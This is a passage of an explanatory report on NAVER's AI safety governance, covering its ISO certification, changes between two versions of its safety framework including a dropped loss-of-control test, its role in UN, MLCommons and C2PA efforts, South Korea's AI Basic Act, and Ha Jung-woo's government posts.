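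The certificate is good evidence that NAVER has documented procedures for finding, rating and handling risks, including a company-wide risk classification called N-ARTI and an evaluation tool called N-ASET. It is much weaker evidence that AI Tab gives safe answers, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, and a company can follow a careful process and still release a model with a serious flaw. The certificate does not automatically cover NAVER's other AI products, though Yoo Bong-seok said NAVER would extend the same safety system to its other AI agents.

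South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which NAVER lists among the bodies it works with, may provide tests of the models themselves. The institute had kept its evaluations of major Korean and foreign models private since it opened in November 2024, but in June 2026 it decided to gradually release more of them, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). A published result for HyperCLOVA X would be more useful than another certificate because readers could compare it with results for models that NAVER did not choose.

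### What became of the loss-of-control test

ASF 2.0 contains no test for loss of control, and it drops ASF Beta's three-month cycle and sixfold trigger. NAVER describes the new risk categories as building on the misuse risks in ASF Beta, but doesn't mention the loss-of-control risks or explain why they were left out.

NAVER may have dropped the test, or it may have kept ASF Beta in force for models and added ASF 2.0 for services. The best evidence for the second explanation is that ASF Beta is still on NAVER's site with the AI Safety Center named as its manager, a detail NAVER would be unlikely to add to a document it no longer used. But NAVER presents 2.0 as the next version of the same framework, which would normally mean that it replaces the first. It is somewhat more likely that NAVER dropped the test, because if it still ran a quarterly check on its models, it would probably have mentioned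 this in the new safety framework.

On a three-month schedule, NAVER would have made about eight assessments between June 2024 and July 2026. Neither version of the framework includes any results from them or confirms that they took place.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the test, since it had no threshold and could not have stopped anything by itself. NAVER's staff may also have decided that a search assistant was much more likely to mislead a shopper than to disempower humanity. AI Tab runs on a search version of HyperCLOVA X whose size and structure NAVER adjusted for speed, according to ZDNet Korea's *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?…네이버, 모델 개발 전략 다변화* (2026).

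NAVER acknowledges in ASF 2.0 that AI agents now reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and promises to examine new risks as they appear. In June 2026, its cloud subsidiary released a small HyperCLOVA X model that can run on drones and tactical vehicles. Under ASF Beta, a model built for that use would probably have counted as special-purpose, so NAVER would have had to restrict it to authorized users or withhold it.

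The Future AI Center is not an obvious candidate to run the missing test either. In October 2026, its AI Lab was recruiting interns to work on world models, which generate realistic surroundings that respond to actions and could help robots or self-driving cars predict what happens next. The lab focuses on long-term research and publishing papers, while NAVER Cloud develops models for particular industries. The same month, a NAVER representative told ZDNet Korea that the company was still improving HyperCLOVA X and adding parameters. Under the 2024 rules, a big enough increase would have required an immediate assessment.

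## The center's part in outside AI policy

Governments that want to regulate AI need advice from people who build and test it, most of whom work for companies. A company safety unit can therefore influence a rule long before a parliament votes on it, by advising its drafters or helping to write a test that regulators later adopt. NAVER did both in 2024, but rarely in the Future AI Center's name. Ha did much of the work himself, and NAVER's founder and a company lawyer gave two of the most prominent talks.

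### Advice to the United Nations

In October 2023 the UN set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI and gave it about a year to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. Ha advised the body. He told The Asia Business Daily in May 2024 that NAVER was contributing to its report as a technical expert and that he joined the video meetings himself.

Ha was not one of the body's 39 members. The South Korean member was Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the country's privacy regulator. Kakao, another Korean internet company, was reportedly contributing too. The United Nations published the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its annexes list the members, dozens of consultation events and 19 specialist sessions, but no outside experts, so the only evidence of Ha's role is what he and NAVER have said about it.

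One recommendation is a global framework for AI training data, partly to promote cultural and linguistic diversity. This is close to NAVER's position, but nothing links the recommendation to Ha, and with so many people consulted, he is unlikely to have been the only one asking for it.

### Tests and labels

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, started a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023. The group writes benchmarks for users that include regulators and standards bodies. If a regulator adopts one, the people who wrote the questions have largely decided what counts as an unsafe answer. Ha said NAVER joined at the group's request but did not say which NAVER unit did the work.

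*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, April 2024) describes the group's first benchmark, which has 43,090 test prompts. They cover seven of the group's 13 hazard categories and one use, an adult chatting in English with a general assistant. The paper says this trial version should not be used to assess real systems. An English test would miss most of what NAVER's Korean datasets test for, so the company had something useful to offer the group, which planned to add other languages.

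It is unclear how much NAVER contributed. The paper's list of affiliations does not appear to include the company, though Ha was speaking a month later about benchmarks that were still in progress. In its release on the Geneva event that December, NAVER (2024) says only that it "played a role". *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and many others, 2025), which presents the next version, lists the European Commission's AI Office among its affiliations. Companies in the group could therefore work on a test alongside people from a body that regulates them.

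In July 2024 NAVER joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a technical standard for labeling digital content. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to a picture or video, showing which tool made it and how people have edited it. A newspaper could use this record to check whether a photograph of a flood came from an image generator. The method fails if the record is missing, and taking a screenshot usually removes it.

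NAVER was the first Korean member of the AI watermark standards alliance, according to *Eastsoft Joins AI Watermark Technology Standards Alliance 'C2A4'* in Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily). The alliance had more than 90 member companies, including Google and Microsoft. NAVER joined as a company, and no available source connects the center with the decision.

### Seoul, Bengio and Geneva

Lee Haejin, NAVER's founder, was the company's main speaker at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, the follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit. He joined heads of state in the main session on the first day. Ha presented NAVER's safety work on the second day. Asia Economy's *Global AI Experts Unite* identified Ha by his NAVER Cloud post.

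NAVER also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) lists it among the sixteen signatories. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. A month later, NAVER published ASF Beta without such a threshold for loss of control, so it fell short of its pledge on that point. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no penalty for falling short.

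The meeting with Yoshua Bengio that autumn is the clearest example of safety staff taking part in their professional role, since Ha brought Lee Hwa-ran of the AI Safety Lab. The Asia Business Daily reported that they discussed AI agents, the spread of freely downloadable models such as Meta's Llama, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which was about to open. The newspaper mentioned possible joint research but no agreement. Bengio was also working on an AI safety project led by the British government, so he could have passed on what he learned about NAVER's methods to officials.

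Policy lawyer Park Woo-cheol, not Ha, spoke in Geneva that December. NAVER announced in a headline that it had shared its safety policy "at UN". The event took place at the UN's Geneva office, but the organizers were a human rights think tank, South Korea's diplomatic mission and the Seoul National University group that had helped NAVER write its AI principles. Park explained NAVER's consultation process to a friendly audience, and the UN was not deciding anything.

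### Sovereign AI as a policy argument

In most of these places, NAVER argued that people have to judge an AI system's safety within a particular culture and language, and that countries therefore need their own models.

Lee made this argument most fully in Seoul, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. A search engine lets the user choose from a page of results, but a chatbot gives one answer. Lee argued that if a handful of AI systems answer most of the world's questions, they will shape how people understand their own history, and children will be the most exposed. Ha raised a similar concern at a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*. He said countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa worried that future generations would adapt to American values through American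 AI and lose their regional identity.

Lee's worry about single answers is reasonable, but a national model solves only part of the problem. A Korean student who asks one Korean chatbot about a disputed episode in Korean history still gets one answer. That answer may be better informed than an American model's, but a government can pressure a domestic company more easily than a foreign one. Several competing models in each country would help more, whoever built them. Ha's example was also awkward. He praised France for the growing influence in Africa of Mistral, a French AI company, but a French model is no more local to a user in Kenya than an American one.

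The argument also served NAVER's business. MLex reported that the company had already won contracts from countries worried about depending on superpowers for technology. NAVER Cloud had joined the European AI Alliance, a forum on European AI strategy, in late 2023. Asia Economy's *Naver Recognized for 'Korean AI' Sovereignty... Joins 'European AI Alliance'* treated the membership as recognition of Korean AI as a "sovereign technology", and reported that NAVER hoped for results in Europe like those it had achieved in the Middle East.

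NAVER had a commercial reason to prefer building another large model to the cheaper remedy of local tests, though this does not make the argument wrong.

### Ha's views on Korean law

Ha had influence in Seoul before he joined the government. His SEMICON Korea biography lists several government advisory roles, including heading a task force on frontier AI.

At the July 2024 seminar, he called for a basic AI law and urged parliament to pass a bill on promoting the AI industry and building trust. He wanted lawmakers to prepare it carefully, starting with the basics. Since that would probably take a long time, he suggested separately passing two narrower laws, one to promote the industry and one to teach people about AI. Four weeks later, in his interview with MLex, he gave such laws priority over a comprehensive act.

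The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because both propose the same narrower laws. In July he offered them as a fallback in case the basic law took too long, and by August they were his first choice. He may have changed his mind about the timetable, or MLex may have shortened a more careful answer. Neither of the narrower laws would have required AI companies to do anything about safety. He ran a safety unit and did not oppose safety rules, but he was content for them to come later.

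### What the AI Basic Act requires of NAVER

The National Assembly passed a single basic act after all, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the act's duties into three tracks, which cover transparency, the safety of the most powerful models, and "high-impact" uses.

The transparency rules affect NAVER most directly. The company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and clearly label output that people could mistake for reality, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that the labeling rules are looser while the content stays inside the service. An icon next to a generated picture might be enough in NAVER's own app, but the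 icon is lost when a user downloads the picture. A C2PA record can stay with the file, which gives NAVER's C2PA membership a practical use.

The safety track probably does not apply to HyperCLOVA X yet. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the threshold at 10^26 calculations in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text. A model with 204 billion parameters, the size of the original HyperCLOVA, would reach the threshold after training on about 82 trillion tokens. NAVER can therefore call HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in its policy posts without being subject to the law's duties for frontier models.

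High-impact uses include credit evaluation and loan screening, so NAVER's financial business could have to comply even if its search engine does not. The developer or operator of such a system must manage its risks, keep people supervising it and document what it has done. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee criticized the law in November 2026 for leaving it unclear who owes which duties. The lawyer also said the law has too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. That gap matters to NAVER because its AI Tab can make bookings.

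The fine for a missing label is up to 30 million won (about $20,400), which is less than two minutes of NAVER's revenue. An order to suspend a service would hurt the company far more. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the science ministry is deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

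ZDNet Korea reported in September 2026 that a study group had begun drafting amendments to the law and was also considering AI agents.

### Ha in government

In June 2025, President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha senior secretary for AI, a new post covering AI policy and the country's investment in AI infrastructure. According to The Korea Times (2025), Ha had been arguing in lectures that the government should secure AI chips and provide them to domestic companies, which would release Korean language models as open source in return. NAVER was an obvious candidate to receive the chips.

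Eight days later the president nominated Han Seong-sook, a former NAVER chief executive, as minister for small businesses and startups. Asia Economy's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive Appointments* reported that some observers expected certain companies to benefit. A presidential official replied that people had to discard the idea of favoritism, because South Korea needed recruits from business to revive its economy. LG, another AI developer, also lost a leader to the government when the president chose the head of its AI research institute as science minister.

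The official explained why the government hired from industry but offered no safeguard, such as keeping Ha out of decisions that affected NAVER. The question returned in June 2026, when the president nominated Han as prime minister. An industry insider told Asia Economy that NAVER's direct interests were unlikely to be much affected, because of concern about so many people coming from one company. That could be true of a contract that journalists are watching, but it is less convincing for a general policy that helps every Korean model developer and so would not look like a favor to NAVER. None of these reports identifies a decision in which Ha favored his old employer.

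By then Ha had left. He offered to resign on 27 April 2026 to run for parliament, and the president accepted the next day. Yi (2026) reported criticism of the gap his departure left at the top of the government's AI strategy. On 3 June Ha lost the by-election in Busan to an independent, Han Dong-hoon.

He returned to government on 31 August as standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. In his first speech he said the gains from AI must not go only to a few companies (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*).

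Ha chaired the 6 November meeting at which the committee adopted principles for AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the government will amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, and clarify companies' current duties rather than add to them. It will legislate quickly if AI misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. The committee also set up task forces to plan for at least a trillion tokens of training data and to test ten or more pairings of Korean AI models with Korean chips. NAVER and its Korean competitors stand to gain from these measures.
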